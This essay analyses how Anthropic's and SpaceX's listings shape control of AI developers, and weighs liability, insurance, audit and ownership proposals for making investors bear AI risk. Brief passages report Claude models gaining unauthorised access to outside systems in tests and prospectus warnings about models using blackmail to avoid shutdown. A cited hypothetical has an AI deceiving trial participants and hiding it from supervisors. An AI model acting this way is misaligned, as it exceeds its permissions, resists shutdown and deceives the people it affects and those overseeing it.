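The Class F share keeps 50.1% of the vote however many other shares Anthropic issues, so a proposal that the founders oppose fails even if everybody else supports it. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so four founders can decide. If the founders cannot agree, the share votes in proportion to everyone else's (The Legal 500, *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7*, 2026). Public investors have less than the remaining 49.9%, because the founders also own Class A shares.

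The first draft of Anthropic's prospectus did not include the founders' share, which Anthropic added in a later draft with no end date. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that the share lapses only if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days and a further 450-day transition runs out, or if a supermajority of the founders gives it up.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that the structure could lead to decisions that conflict with the company's financial interests, even in the long term, and "negatively impact the value" of Class A shares. Anthropic also said it might delay or abandon business opportunities for the sake of its mission. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, called the structure "deviously self-serving" and wanted a much larger discount on the shares.

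### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop AI for humanity's long-term benefit. At most such companies, shareholders choose the directors, but Anthropic gave the power to choose most of its directors to a trust whose five trustees own no Anthropic shares. One trustee is Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, under which the trust would elect one of five directors at first and eventually three. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees had become a majority of the board, as Kingston, a business ethics professor, noted when reviewing the trust's influence.

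The trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, directly. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that it has to work through the directors it elects. If the trustees thought a model too dangerous to release and Amodei disagreed, they would have to persuade their four directors to overrule or replace him. If those directors refused, the trustees would have to replace them first.

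In DT Next's *Corporate experiment*, the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried says that a board committee the founders control can help overrule one of the trust's four appointments. That would leave the trust with appointees in only three of the seven board seats, short of a majority. Fried thinks the changes before the listing "watered down" the trust's authority but did not fundamentally change how Anthropic is governed.

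The blogger thezvi adds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if employees side with them. Employees would vote with their Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity.

After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic. Israel told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Anthropic's founders and staff would have a formal way to overrule the trust, so they might not need to threaten a walkout as OpenAI's staff did. But the same power would also make the trustees easier to defeat if they were the cautious ones.

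The trustees' expertise is also uncertain. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes them as experienced in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but thezvi considers the trust a good governance body and not an AI safety body. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, which Boeing's board lacked before its crashes. KSL reports that the committee's members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

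Public investors would find it very hard to get rid of the trust. Before the listing, Whitehead warned in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future* that a supermajority of shareholders could dissolve the trust without the trustees' consent. Taking back the trust's board seats now requires the support of 85% of all Class A shares, even after the founders' special share has gone, so holders of just over 15% could block the move.

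### Musk's votes and Texas law

SpaceX has a simpler structure. In its *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026), SpaceX offered Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Class B shares carry ten, and Musk owned 93.6% of them before the offering. With his Class A shares, they gave him 85.1% of the votes, according to investingLive's *SpaceX files for Nasdaq IPO with Musk retaining 85.1% voting control* (2026). He owned only about 42% of the company.

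Investors objected in a letter that only Class B shareholders can remove Musk as chief executive, chair or director (Fortune, 2026). He therefore cannot be removed from those jobs without his own votes. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds, also wrote to SpaceX, arguing that every share should have one vote (CII, 2026).

Musk moved SpaceX's legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, after a Delaware judge cancelled his pay package at Tesla. A later ruling reversed that decision, but SpaceX stayed in Texas. In 2025 Texas passed a law that helps companies resist shareholder suits. According to the Texas Lawbook, a company can now bar shareholders from bringing a derivative suit unless they own a minimum stake, which the company can set as high as 3%. The law also narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records, which Boeing's shareholders used to build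 their case.

SpaceX set 3% as the minimum stake needed to bring an oversight suit like the ones against Boeing's directors. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* puts that stake at roughly $37 billion, based on an earlier valuation. At the public offering price, it would be worth about $53 billion, or 70% of the value of all the shares sold in the offering. It is therefore almost impossible for a typical pension fund to bring such a suit, however badly SpaceX's board might oversee xAI.

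SpaceX also restricted claims by investors who say it misled them. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer* (2026) describes bylaws that require arbitration, limit where investors can bring a case and rule out jury trials and class actions. Suppose 10,000 investors each lose $5,000 because a company hid a danger. A law firm might take a joint claim for $50 million, but few investors would pay a lawyer to pursue $5,000 alone.

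### What an ordinary shareholder can still do

| | Anthropic | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Sell the shares | Yes | Yes |
| Vote for directors | On three of seven seats, but the founders have 50.1% | Yes, but Musk has about 85% |
| Vote to remove the chief executive | No, the board decides | No, only Class B holders can |
| Make a proposal | Yes, but the founders can defeat it | Only with a large holding, and Musk can defeat it |
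| Sue directors on the company's behalf | Yes, within Delaware's limits | Only with 3% of the shares |

Even making a proposal takes time or money. Under the usual American rule, someone who bought $2,000 of Anthropic's shares at the listing would have to hold them until November 2029 before making a proposal. At SpaceX, a proposer needs $1 million in shares or a 3% stake, according to Particle News' *SpaceX IPO filing locks in Musk's control and curbs shareholder rights*. The proposer must also ask the holders of 67% of the votes for their support, according to *The Three Layer Cake* in the newsletter capefearadvisors, and those holders have to include Musk.

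Selling is therefore the main option, but index funds cannot sell freely. Whitehead points out that Nasdaq's new rules let a very large company join the Nasdaq-100 after 15 trading days instead of three months. Funds that track the index must then buy the company's shares and hold them while it stays in the index, whatever they think of its governance.

### Protection from haste and from care

Weak shareholders are not necessarily bad for the public. Before 2008, banks with more institutional ownership took more risk, and the institutions may have encouraged it. If Anthropic's investors wanted to release a model before the company had finished testing it, they could not elect a board that would agree. Anthropic's founders have also been somewhat willing to accept a costly dispute. The Business Times reports that the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk in March 2026, and argues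 that control of the votes lets Amodei refuse the Pentagon's demands.

The same protection also works against shareholders who want a company to be more careful. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. Shareholders had tried for years to raise the subject at its annual meetings, but Meta resisted. Because Mark Zuckerberg controlled the votes, they could never force the company to act.

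The public therefore depends on what the people in control want. Anthropic's founders each held about 240 million shares or rights to shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, so each gains less personally from a higher share price. But if delay lowered the price by 5%, each founder would still lose about $1 billion on paper, including $800 million pledged to charity.

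Anthropic's trustees have no shares to protect and can replace most of the board if the founders become reckless. SpaceX's public shareholders have no equivalent. If Musk decided to rush a dangerous xAI model, the board would have to overrule him to stop it, and he can choose the board's members.

### Suppliers with a stake in growth

Investors can also pressure a company by controlling its access to money, and Anthropic needs a great deal of it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* puts its spending commitments at about $895 billion, almost all of it for computing power, equipment leases and data centres. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The public offering added about $79 billion, and technology companies agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares alongside it. Anthropic would still need roughly $660 billion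 from future revenue or new funding, although some payments run until 2045.

Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, after a profit of $974 million in the second. The loss looks worse than it was because it included a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme. The company is growing fast, with revenue of about $17 billion in the quarter, but it has to keep growing to pay for what it has ordered.

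About $70 billion of the commitments is due within a year, or about $5.8 billion a month. Many of the cloud contracts require payment whether or not Anthropic uses the computers, so pausing training would not reduce the bill much.

But a short pause would not necessarily waste the money. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity because customers wanted more computing than it had. It could use some of the computers freed by a pause to serve customers. A long delay to a new model would be more dangerous for the business, because customers might move to a competitor while Anthropic still had to pay its bills.

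Anthropic pays some of its largest investors for goods and services. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reports that Amazon would hold 14.7% of the company after the offering and Google 13.7%. Anthropic has committed about $110 billion to Amazon and $121 billion to Google. Broadcom, which agreed to buy $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, stands to receive about $161 billion through equipment leases. Nvidia and Microsoft are also investors.

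Shareholders that also sell to a company can profit from spending that hurts its other shareholders. Suppose Anthropic buys $10 billion of computing from Google that it turns out not to need. Google owns 13.7% of Anthropic, so it bears about $1.4 billion of the waste. If Google keeps 30% of the price as profit, it earns $3 billion from the sale, for a net gain of about $1.6 billion. Google gains as long as its profit margin is above 13.7%, while an ordinary shareholder only loses.

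Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, so they can't vote for a larger order or a faster schedule. They can influence Anthropic through prices, contracts and the supply of chips, but they don't always want it to grow faster. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* says that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly saw Anthropic as a competitor and had been unwilling to provide all the computing it needed. SpaceX is in a similar position, because its AI unit competes with Anthropic but could receive up to $120.5 billion from it.

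### Whether investors want a careful developer

Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argued in *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (The Korea Times, November 2026) that stock market listings could make AI safer. Zhang says public pressure for safety rules has been weak partly because safety failures have not directly cost most people money. Listings could tie ordinary people's savings and pensions to AI developers' share prices, so that an accident, a lawsuit or a government investigation would cost them money and give them a reason to demand safer practices. Zhang would also use securities law to require independent safety audits.

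Part of this argument holds even if shareholders lack voting power. A pension saver who cannot outvote Anthropic's founders can still vote in an election, and pension funds can lobby for stricter laws. Large listed companies also have more to lose. If the hypothetical developer were worth $2 trillion instead of $100 billion, the added risk from moving faster would cost its owners an expected $18 billion instead of $0.9 billion.

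But $18 billion is only 0.9% of the larger company's value. If moving faster would raise the share price by 1%, its owners would still gain overall. A higher valuation makes owners more cautious only if the gains from speed do not grow with it.

Listings could also lead more people to oppose regulation. Zhang acknowledges that excessive rules could harm a company's growth. Suppose a saver has $100,000 in a fund that keeps 3% of its money in AI developers. If their shares became worthless, the saver would lose $3,000. If a new safety law lowered the share prices by 10%, the saver would lose $300 immediately and might blame the politicians who passed it. The saver would find it much harder to notice an accident that the law had prevented.

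Investors have shown little sign so far of asking for more safety. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, took many calls from investment managers in the months before the listing. They asked about business strategy, and few asked about the company's unusual governance. Underwood expected Anthropic to put safety ahead of profit and thought this might deter some investors.

Demand for Anthropic's shares suggests that its warnings put off few investors. Before the listing, Anthropic reported four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Nearly a third of its draft prospectus dealt with risks, including models that might resort to blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Investors nevertheless ordered several times as many shares as Anthropic was selling, and the price rose by more than 34% on the first day.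 They may have trusted the company to manage the dangers, or expected the profits to outweigh them, or they may not have believed its warnings about putting safety first.

Investors react when growth disappoints. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, though revenue still rose about 45% in those three months. Thezvi, using prediction markets, estimated that the news lowered the company's expected value by about 4%. No listed developer has provided an equally clear test of how investors react to a safety delay. OpenAI was private when it paused training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic's shares had traded for only about two weeks by early December.

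The fall in SpaceX's share price is some evidence that investors care about governance, but not that they care about safety in particular. The shares peaked at $225.64 on 16 June, then fell by more than 20% within a week. The National Law Review (2026) attributes the fall to analysts' caution, financial pressure and a backlash against SpaceX's governance. The complaints concerned Musk's votes, his pay and the limits on lawsuits, all of which affect shareholders themselves. A 20% fall from the peak would still have left the shares at about $180, a third more than investors had paid in the offering.

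### Amodei's pledge and call for legislation

On the day of Anthropic's listing, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and would remain under human control. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote. He added that the money from the offering made this promise easier to keep. That is plausible for the next few years, because Anthropic has enough cash to survive a delay and shareholders who dislike one cannot replace its board.

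The promise does not specify what evidence of safety would be enough, and the public cannot enforce it. If Amodei changed his mind, the trust could replace directors who went along with him, but it would first have to learn that something was wrong.

Anthropic has been more reluctant to slow down while its competitors continue. From the prospectus, thezvi concluded that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company on its own initiative, but would take the other steps towards pacing AI only if the whole industry did. Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to help build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't. It could therefore keep Amodei's promise to check each system carefully and still be under pressure to move on to the next one as soon as possible.

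Amodei has asked for a law to deal with this problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside AI companies. He opposes a general pause, but under his proposal the government could block risky training, and developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

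David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The accusation deserves some attention, because a company as rich as Anthropic can afford tests and delays that might ruin a smaller competitor. But if a law made every developer wait, each would also lose less by being careful. The law would also apply to SpaceX, where Musk has the votes to overrule every other shareholder and no trust can replace the board.

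## Proposals to make AI investors bear or see more of the risk

Amodei's plan would let the government restrain AI developers directly. Other proposals would leave more decisions to companies but make investors pay for more of the harm or help them see the danger sooner. Each deals with at least one of the four conditions for shareholder monitoring: that owners bear the cost, see the risk, have the power to act and can act in time.

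| Proposal | What it would mainly improve | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders pay beyond their investment | Owners bear more of the cost | Lawmakers and courts |
| Developers pay for one another's disasters | Developers bear more of the cost, and rivals watch the risk | Lawmakers and courts |
| Damages for near-disasters | Owners pay while there is still time to act | Courts or lawmakers |
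| Compulsory insurance | An outside expert examines the risk | Lawmakers and an insurance supervisor |
| Safety audits | Directors, and perhaps owners, see the risk | Lawmakers or a financial regulator |
| Worldwide ownership | More of the people at risk are owners | Companies and governments |

### Shareholders who owe more than they invested

The most direct proposal came from Hansmann and Kraakman in 1991. If a company could not pay for the harm it had done to outsiders, its shareholders would owe the rest in proportion to their shares. Lenders and suppliers, who can negotiate their own terms, could still collect only from the company.

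Suppose a fire at a hotel company does $200 million more damage than the company can pay for. Under a proportional rule, an investor with 5% of the shares would owe $10 million. Partnerships usually follow a harsher rule, under which victims can collect everything from any partner who has the money. A rich investor with 5% might then owe the full $200 million, and would have to keep checking how much the other shareholders could pay. Under the proportional rule, a share carries the same liability whoever owns it, so people can keep trading shares much as they do now.

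Because shares change hands, the law would also have to specify which shareholders owe the money. If liability fell on whoever owned shares on the day of the court's judgment, investors would sell beforehand, perhaps to buyers with no assets to seize. If it fell on whoever owned them at the time of the harm, courts would struggle with a danger like asbestos, which hurt people gradually over decades. Hansmann and Kraakman would hold liable whoever owned shares at the earliest of three moments: when victims file claims, when managers learn that claims are very likely, or when the company dissolves without a successor that takes on its debts. An investor who suspected a danger before the managers did could still escape liability by selling, but the sale would lower the share price and so alert others to the danger.

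Hansmann and Kraakman thought that shareholders could usually pay, because they doubted that even a catastrophe would cost more than about five times a listed company's value. At that level, someone with $5,000 of a $100,000 portfolio in the company would lose $25,000. The hypothetical AI developer could cause damage of twenty times its value, so the same investor would lose the entire $100,000. Investors with more of their savings in the company would go bankrupt, leaving victims unpaid.

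The rule could still change the developer's decision to accept an extra 0.9% risk of disaster for a gain of $5 billion. Courts would need to collect only about $556 billion, a little over a quarter of the damage, for the expected liability from the faster schedule to exceed that gain.

Shareholders would owe money in proportion to the shares they owned, regardless of their voting power. Musk, who owned about 42% of SpaceX before it listed, would owe about 42% of any damages that SpaceX could not pay. The liability would therefore reach the one person who can overrule everyone else at the company. At Anthropic, the seven founders control just over half of the votes but own only about a tenth of the company, so other shareholders, who cannot outvote them, would owe most of the unpaid damages.

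### Whether investors would escape

Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor, argued that financial markets would defeat the rule. Investors beyond the courts' reach would buy shares of dangerous companies, and everyone else would buy safer ones. Both groups could then use other financial contracts to spread their risks much as before. In *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability*, Hansmann and Kraakman (1992) identified four ways to avoid the rule in Grundfest's argument and tried to block each one.

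| Escape route | Proposed answer |
|---|---|
| The company raises money through substitutes for shares, such as bonds that investors can convert into shares | Courts treat the substitutes as shares if the company uses them to avoid liability |
| Investors hold the shares through a fund that owns nothing else | Courts charge the people who put money into the fund |
| Investors own too little to be worth pursuing | A federal law puts all the claims in one court and makes shareholders pay the cost of collecting from them |
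| Investors live in a country that will not enforce the judgment | In risky industries, at least 60% of shareholders must be within reach of American courts, unless the company buys a great deal of insurance |

The first route is of limited use. A company that replaced 90% of its shares with substitutes might save nothing, because the remaining shareholders would still owe all the unpaid damages. Hansmann and Kraakman also point to the corporate income tax, which still raises a lot of money even though companies can reduce it by borrowing instead of selling shares.

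They found foreign owners the hardest problem, and admitted that their figure of 60% was arbitrary and that the whole system might cost more than it was worth. Their answers are plausible, but although the plan relies on private owners, it would require a lot of government involvement, including new federal laws, a special court procedure and a way to track who owns risky companies.

### A limited version for large financial firms

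Romano, Enriques and Macey (2020), in *Extended Shareholder Liability for Systematically Important Financial Institutions*, proposed a modern form of double liability for firms whose collapse could spread through the financial system. A shareholder's total exposure would be

average share price × (1 + score)

The average share price covers the year ending one month before the firm fails or the government rescues it. The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the financial system could fail along with the firm. For a firm with an average share price of $100 and a score of 0.6, the formula gives $160.

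The article seems to count the original investment in this figure. It says an investor would face five times as much liability at a bank with a score of 0.5 as at one with a score of 0.1. That ratio holds for the extra $50 and $10, but not for the totals of $150 and $110.

Everyone who owned shares in the final year would pay according to how long they held them, even if they had not been careless. Selling in the last week would therefore save an investor very little.

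Romano and colleagues reject unlimited liability because banks also benefit people who do not pay them. In their example, a bank is equally likely to succeed or fail. Success earns the bank $70 and brings others $40, while failure does $100 of damage. On average, society gains $5. But if the owners had to pay for all the damage, they would expect to lose $15 and would close the bank.

Extra liability also makes it more expensive to raise money by selling shares, so companies may borrow more and hold less capital to absorb losses. Regulators already require banks to hold a minimum amount of capital, and Romano and colleagues would reduce shareholders' extra liability at banks that held more. AI developers have no such minimum, so a law applying this plan to them would probably need to add one.

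The limit on liability would make the plan much less useful for AI. Doubling what the hypothetical developer's owners could lose would raise their expected loss from $0.9 billion to $1.8 billion, and they would still take the risk for the $5 billion gain. The evidence that double liability made banks somewhat safer in the Depression is weak support for the plan, because the damage from an AI disaster could far exceed the value of the company that caused it.

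### Rivals who share the bill

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when a frontier AI developer cannot pay all the damages it owes, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, estimated roughly from measures such as its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. Similarly, American states already make insurance companies help pay the customers of an insurer that fails.

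The plan's main attraction is that rivals understand the technology far better than a pension fund does. Suppose the hypothetical developer has five rivals that would share the bill equally. A disaster at the developer would leave $1.9 trillion unpaid, or $380 billion for each rival. The extra 0.9% risk would cost each rival an expected $3.4 billion, or about $17 billion in total. That is more than three times what the developer would gain by hurrying, so the rivals could afford to pay it to wait.

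AI companies might also share their safety tools. At present, a company has little financial reason to develop a tool that detects dangerous behaviour in AI systems, because competitors can easily copy it. If the company had to pay for their disasters, it would want them to have the tool.

Competitors who pay one another to slow down look a lot like a cartel. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be legal, but suggests an explicit exemption from competition law to remove any doubt. The competitors would also need access to one another's secrets, and each might hope the others would do the checking.

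A developer might also become more reckless if it knew that its rivals would help pay. Friedman's simplest answer is to charge the rivals only after the responsible company has run out of money, so that the company still loses as much as it would today. Friedman also considers charging them earlier if the company's survival would be valuable, for instance because it was close to a major safety breakthrough. That exception would be dangerous, since every developer would have a reason to present itself as indispensable.

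The public now bears the unpaid damage, and rivals would at least be better placed than the public to object to a developer's recklessness. But rivals would owe nothing unless a court first held the developer liable, so a pensioner who cannot tell which company's model cloned a voice would be no better off.

### Damages for near-disasters

Under any of these plans, shareholders would pay only after a disaster. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes that courts charge developers for the risk of a catastrophe when a smaller accident occurs.

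In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that using this system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of damage on average. It therefore adds

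0.2% × $1 trillion = $2 billion

in punitive damages, which are damages beyond what the victims lost. Each participant would receive an extra $20 million.

A large developer could pay $2 billion but not $1 trillion. Its shareholders would lose money while the company could still fix or withdraw the system, so the plan would make owners bear the cost and help them act in time.

American courts would first have to change how they award punitive damages. They normally require malice or recklessness, and they are wary of awards many times larger than the victims' losses. In this example, the punitive damages are 200 times those losses. Weil replies that state courts have the power to change these rules, and that lawmakers could do it sooner and more clearly.

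It is also hard to see how a jury could choose 0.2% rather than 0.02%, which would make the award $200 million, or 2%, which would make it $20 billion. Weil argues that regulators must make the same kind of estimate when they decide how strict to be, and must make it before anything has gone wrong. This is a fair reply, but a single verdict could still be wrong by billions of dollars.

A more serious problem is that there may be no near-disaster to sue over. If the system had only a one-in-ten chance of causing a small failure that led to this award, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for a risk that costs everyone else an expected $2 billion. Weil accepts that the plan works poorly if such failures are unlikely, but sees no strong reason to think they are.

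Companies might also hide their near-disasters, a worry Shapira and Zingales raised about larger penalties for pollution. OpenAI and Anthropic might have been less open about their models' break-ins in 2026 if each disclosure could have cost them $2 billion. Lawmakers would therefore probably need to make such reports compulsory.

If heavy liability would discourage useful AI, Weil would rather have governments subsidise the benefits than let developers impose risks on other people without paying for them.

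### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance as their models became more dangerous. A developer could release a model only if an insurer agreed to cover it or investors put up enough money to cover the risk themselves. Someone outside the company would then have a financial reason to examine the model before its release.

Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's inspections, conditions and prices more than make up for the carelessness that being insured can encourage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) examines when that is likely. Trout works for an AI insurance business, which could gain if insurance were required, but the paper also describes how insurance can fail.

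Trout finds that insurers do best when they specialise in one industry and face little competition. If many insurers compete, one that pays for safety research may lose the safer customers to a cheaper rival. Customer-owned insurers have a particularly good record, but the investor-owned American Nuclear Insurers also does well. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and bases its prices partly on the results.

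A badly designed law would require many companies to buy a small amount of cover, perhaps $100 million, against all sorts of AI accidents. Trout expects that insurers would compete on price, exclude catastrophes where they could and wait to learn about the risk from claims. The largest developers would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries.

Trout would instead require only frontier developers to buy insurance, and only against specific catastrophes. Each developer would need at least $2 billion of cover. Insurers could not exclude biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure, and developers could not buy the insurance from their own subsidiaries. Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to offer this cover, so the developers would have to set up a joint insurer. If they failed, the government could force insurance companies to share the risk.

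Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studied insurance against cyberattacks, doubt that insurers can tell how dangerous each developer's technology is. Trout answers that an insurer can still refuse cover until a developer adopts certain protections. It can also charge by the scale of a developer's business, which would discourage companies from releasing products too widely or too soon. But insurers price dangers well only when they have thought of them. Neither insurers nor governments foresaw the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 or the long lockdowns of the COVID-19 pandemic.

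The premium alone would barely affect a large developer. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6–10% of the maximum payout for a few hundred million dollars of cover. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, about one day of Anthropic's revenue. But if a developer could not release a model without cover, an insurer's refusal to cover it could cost the developer billions. The insurer would then act much like a licensing authority, except that it would lose its own money if it approved a dangerous model.

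### Safety audits

Investors cannot respond to a danger they don't know about. Angela Zhang has proposed using securities law to require independent safety audits, which would address this problem. An obvious model is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting frauds at companies such as Enron and WorldCom. The Act requires chief executives to certify their companies' financial reports and managers to assess the controls meant to keep those reports accurate. At larger listed companies, an outside auditor must also report on the controls.

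A safety auditor could start by checking whether a company's safeguards worked as the company claimed, without having to decide whether a model was safe. For example, it could test how quickly a developer can stop a training run, so that a delay like OpenAI's in September 2026 would be found before an emergency.

Six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors without a law requiring it. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists them as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the White House, each will form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. They also promised to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

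| | Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for company accounts | White House commitments, as Reuters reported them |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to hire an auditor | The law requires it | The company agreed to it |
| Supervision of auditors | The Act created a board to inspect them | None announced |
| What investors learn | The auditor's opinion is public | No promise to publish findings |
| Penalty for false statements or failure to comply | Fines, and prison for executives who knowingly certify false reports | None announced |

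A company usually pays its own auditor, who may be reluctant to upset a good client. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act dealt with this partly by restricting what other work auditors could sell to the companies they audited, and by giving the board's audit committee the job of hiring them. Safety auditors also don't yet have anything like the accounting standards that financial auditors check companies against, so two honest auditors could examine the same developer and disagree.

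Lawmakers might also write bad audit rules in a hurry. In an article on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the law professor Roberta Romano argued that laws made during a crisis tend to be poor. This is a good reason to work out the rules for AI audits before a disaster.

Even a perfect audit would not make shareholders want caution, because the hypothetical developer's owners knew the odds exactly and still preferred to move faster. Audits would do more good if regulators, insurers and courts could also use the findings. If only directors saw the findings, investors would learn nothing directly, but a board that ignored a clear warning would be easier to sue.

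### Owners around the world

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes letting people, funds and governments everywhere buy shares in the companies that develop artificial general intelligence. In one version, a single American company would take the lead, and no foreign country could own more than about 20% of it. Governments would promise not to seize the company or impose punitive taxes on it.

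Bostrom mainly hopes the plan will give rival countries a share of the profits, so that they have less reason to race or to resent whoever wins. It could also help with shareholder monitoring, because more of the people a disaster would hurt would own shares. Bostrom calls the plan "basically the status quo" in the industry and offers it, without great confidence, for comparison with other plans.

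Suppose someone owns $1,000 of shares in the hypothetical developer, and a disaster would cost them $20,000 in lost work and savings. Moving faster would raise the shares' value by $50, but the extra 0.9% risk of disaster would cost them an expected $180. This small shareholder should vote for caution. Someone with $1 million of shares would gain $50,000 from moving faster and have a thousand times as many votes.

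The richest 1% of people own almost half of the world's wealth, so wealthy investors would probably dominate. Bostrom replies that ownership would be even more concentrated if the American government owned the project. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everybody has an equal share and 1 means one person has everything, world share ownership scores roughly 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96.

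Wide ownership also does little if a few people keep voting control. In Bostrom's illustration, founders' shares carry 1,000 votes each, though he would prefer to spread votes widely too. SpaceX and Anthropic have already let the public buy shares without giving up control.

Bostrom's plan also conflicts with Hansmann and Kraakman's. They want most of a risky company's owners to be within reach of American courts, while Bostrom wants to attract foreign governments, which are among the hardest owners to collect from. But Bostrom does not expect owners to keep AI safe on their own. In the other half of the plan, governments set safety rules and can stop a company from developing more advanced models.

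### A loss that nobody can collect

Some disasters would be too large for any of these plans. What owners, rivals and insurers can expect to pay for a disaster is

p × c × min(H, W)

where p is the chance of the disaster, c is the chance that courts still work afterwards, H is the harm, and W is everything the courts could collect.

Suppose there is a 0.1% chance of a disaster that would do $50 trillion of harm. Courts would have a 50% chance of surviving it, and could then collect at most $20 trillion. The expected payment is 0.1% × 50% × $20 trillion, or $10 billion, while the expected harm is $50 billion. If the disaster were ten times worse, the expected harm would rise to $500 billion but the expected payment would stay at $10 billion. If no courts could survive the disaster, the expected payment would be zero.

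Friedman cites an estimate that the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial insurance. All American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion of spare capital. A disaster would also reduce what courts could collect, because it would lower the value of the shares and homes that people would have to sell.

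Weil's plan comes closest to avoiding this limit because it makes companies pay for the risk before a disaster happens. If a near-disaster revealed the 0.1% risk, a court could award $50 billion in damages, which a company worth $2 trillion could pay. But if the first serious failure were the disaster itself, no court would have awarded damages beforehand, and the courts might not survive to award them afterwards.

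### Private monitoring that depends on the state

Most of these proposals would use the government's power to make private monitoring work. Shareholders will not volunteer to pay for strangers' losses, and developers have little reason to guarantee their competitors' debts. Somebody must also make sure that insurers can pay and auditors are honest. Even the voluntary audits began with an agreement with the White House.

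The proposals would change what officials have to know and do. A court can collect money from shareholders without understanding how a model works, but an official who divides a shared bill among developers according to their risk needs much of the same knowledge as a safety regulator. Hansmann and Kraakman thought lawmakers should compare the cost of their plan with that of regulating dangerous products and processes directly.

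Lawmakers would also have to keep the rules in force when investors were struggling to pay, which they failed to do with double liability for banks. After an AI disaster, millions of people with pensions in AI companies might owe money just as their savings collapsed, and they would have good reason to demand that the government cancel their debts. Investors who expect this have less reason to be careful beforehand.
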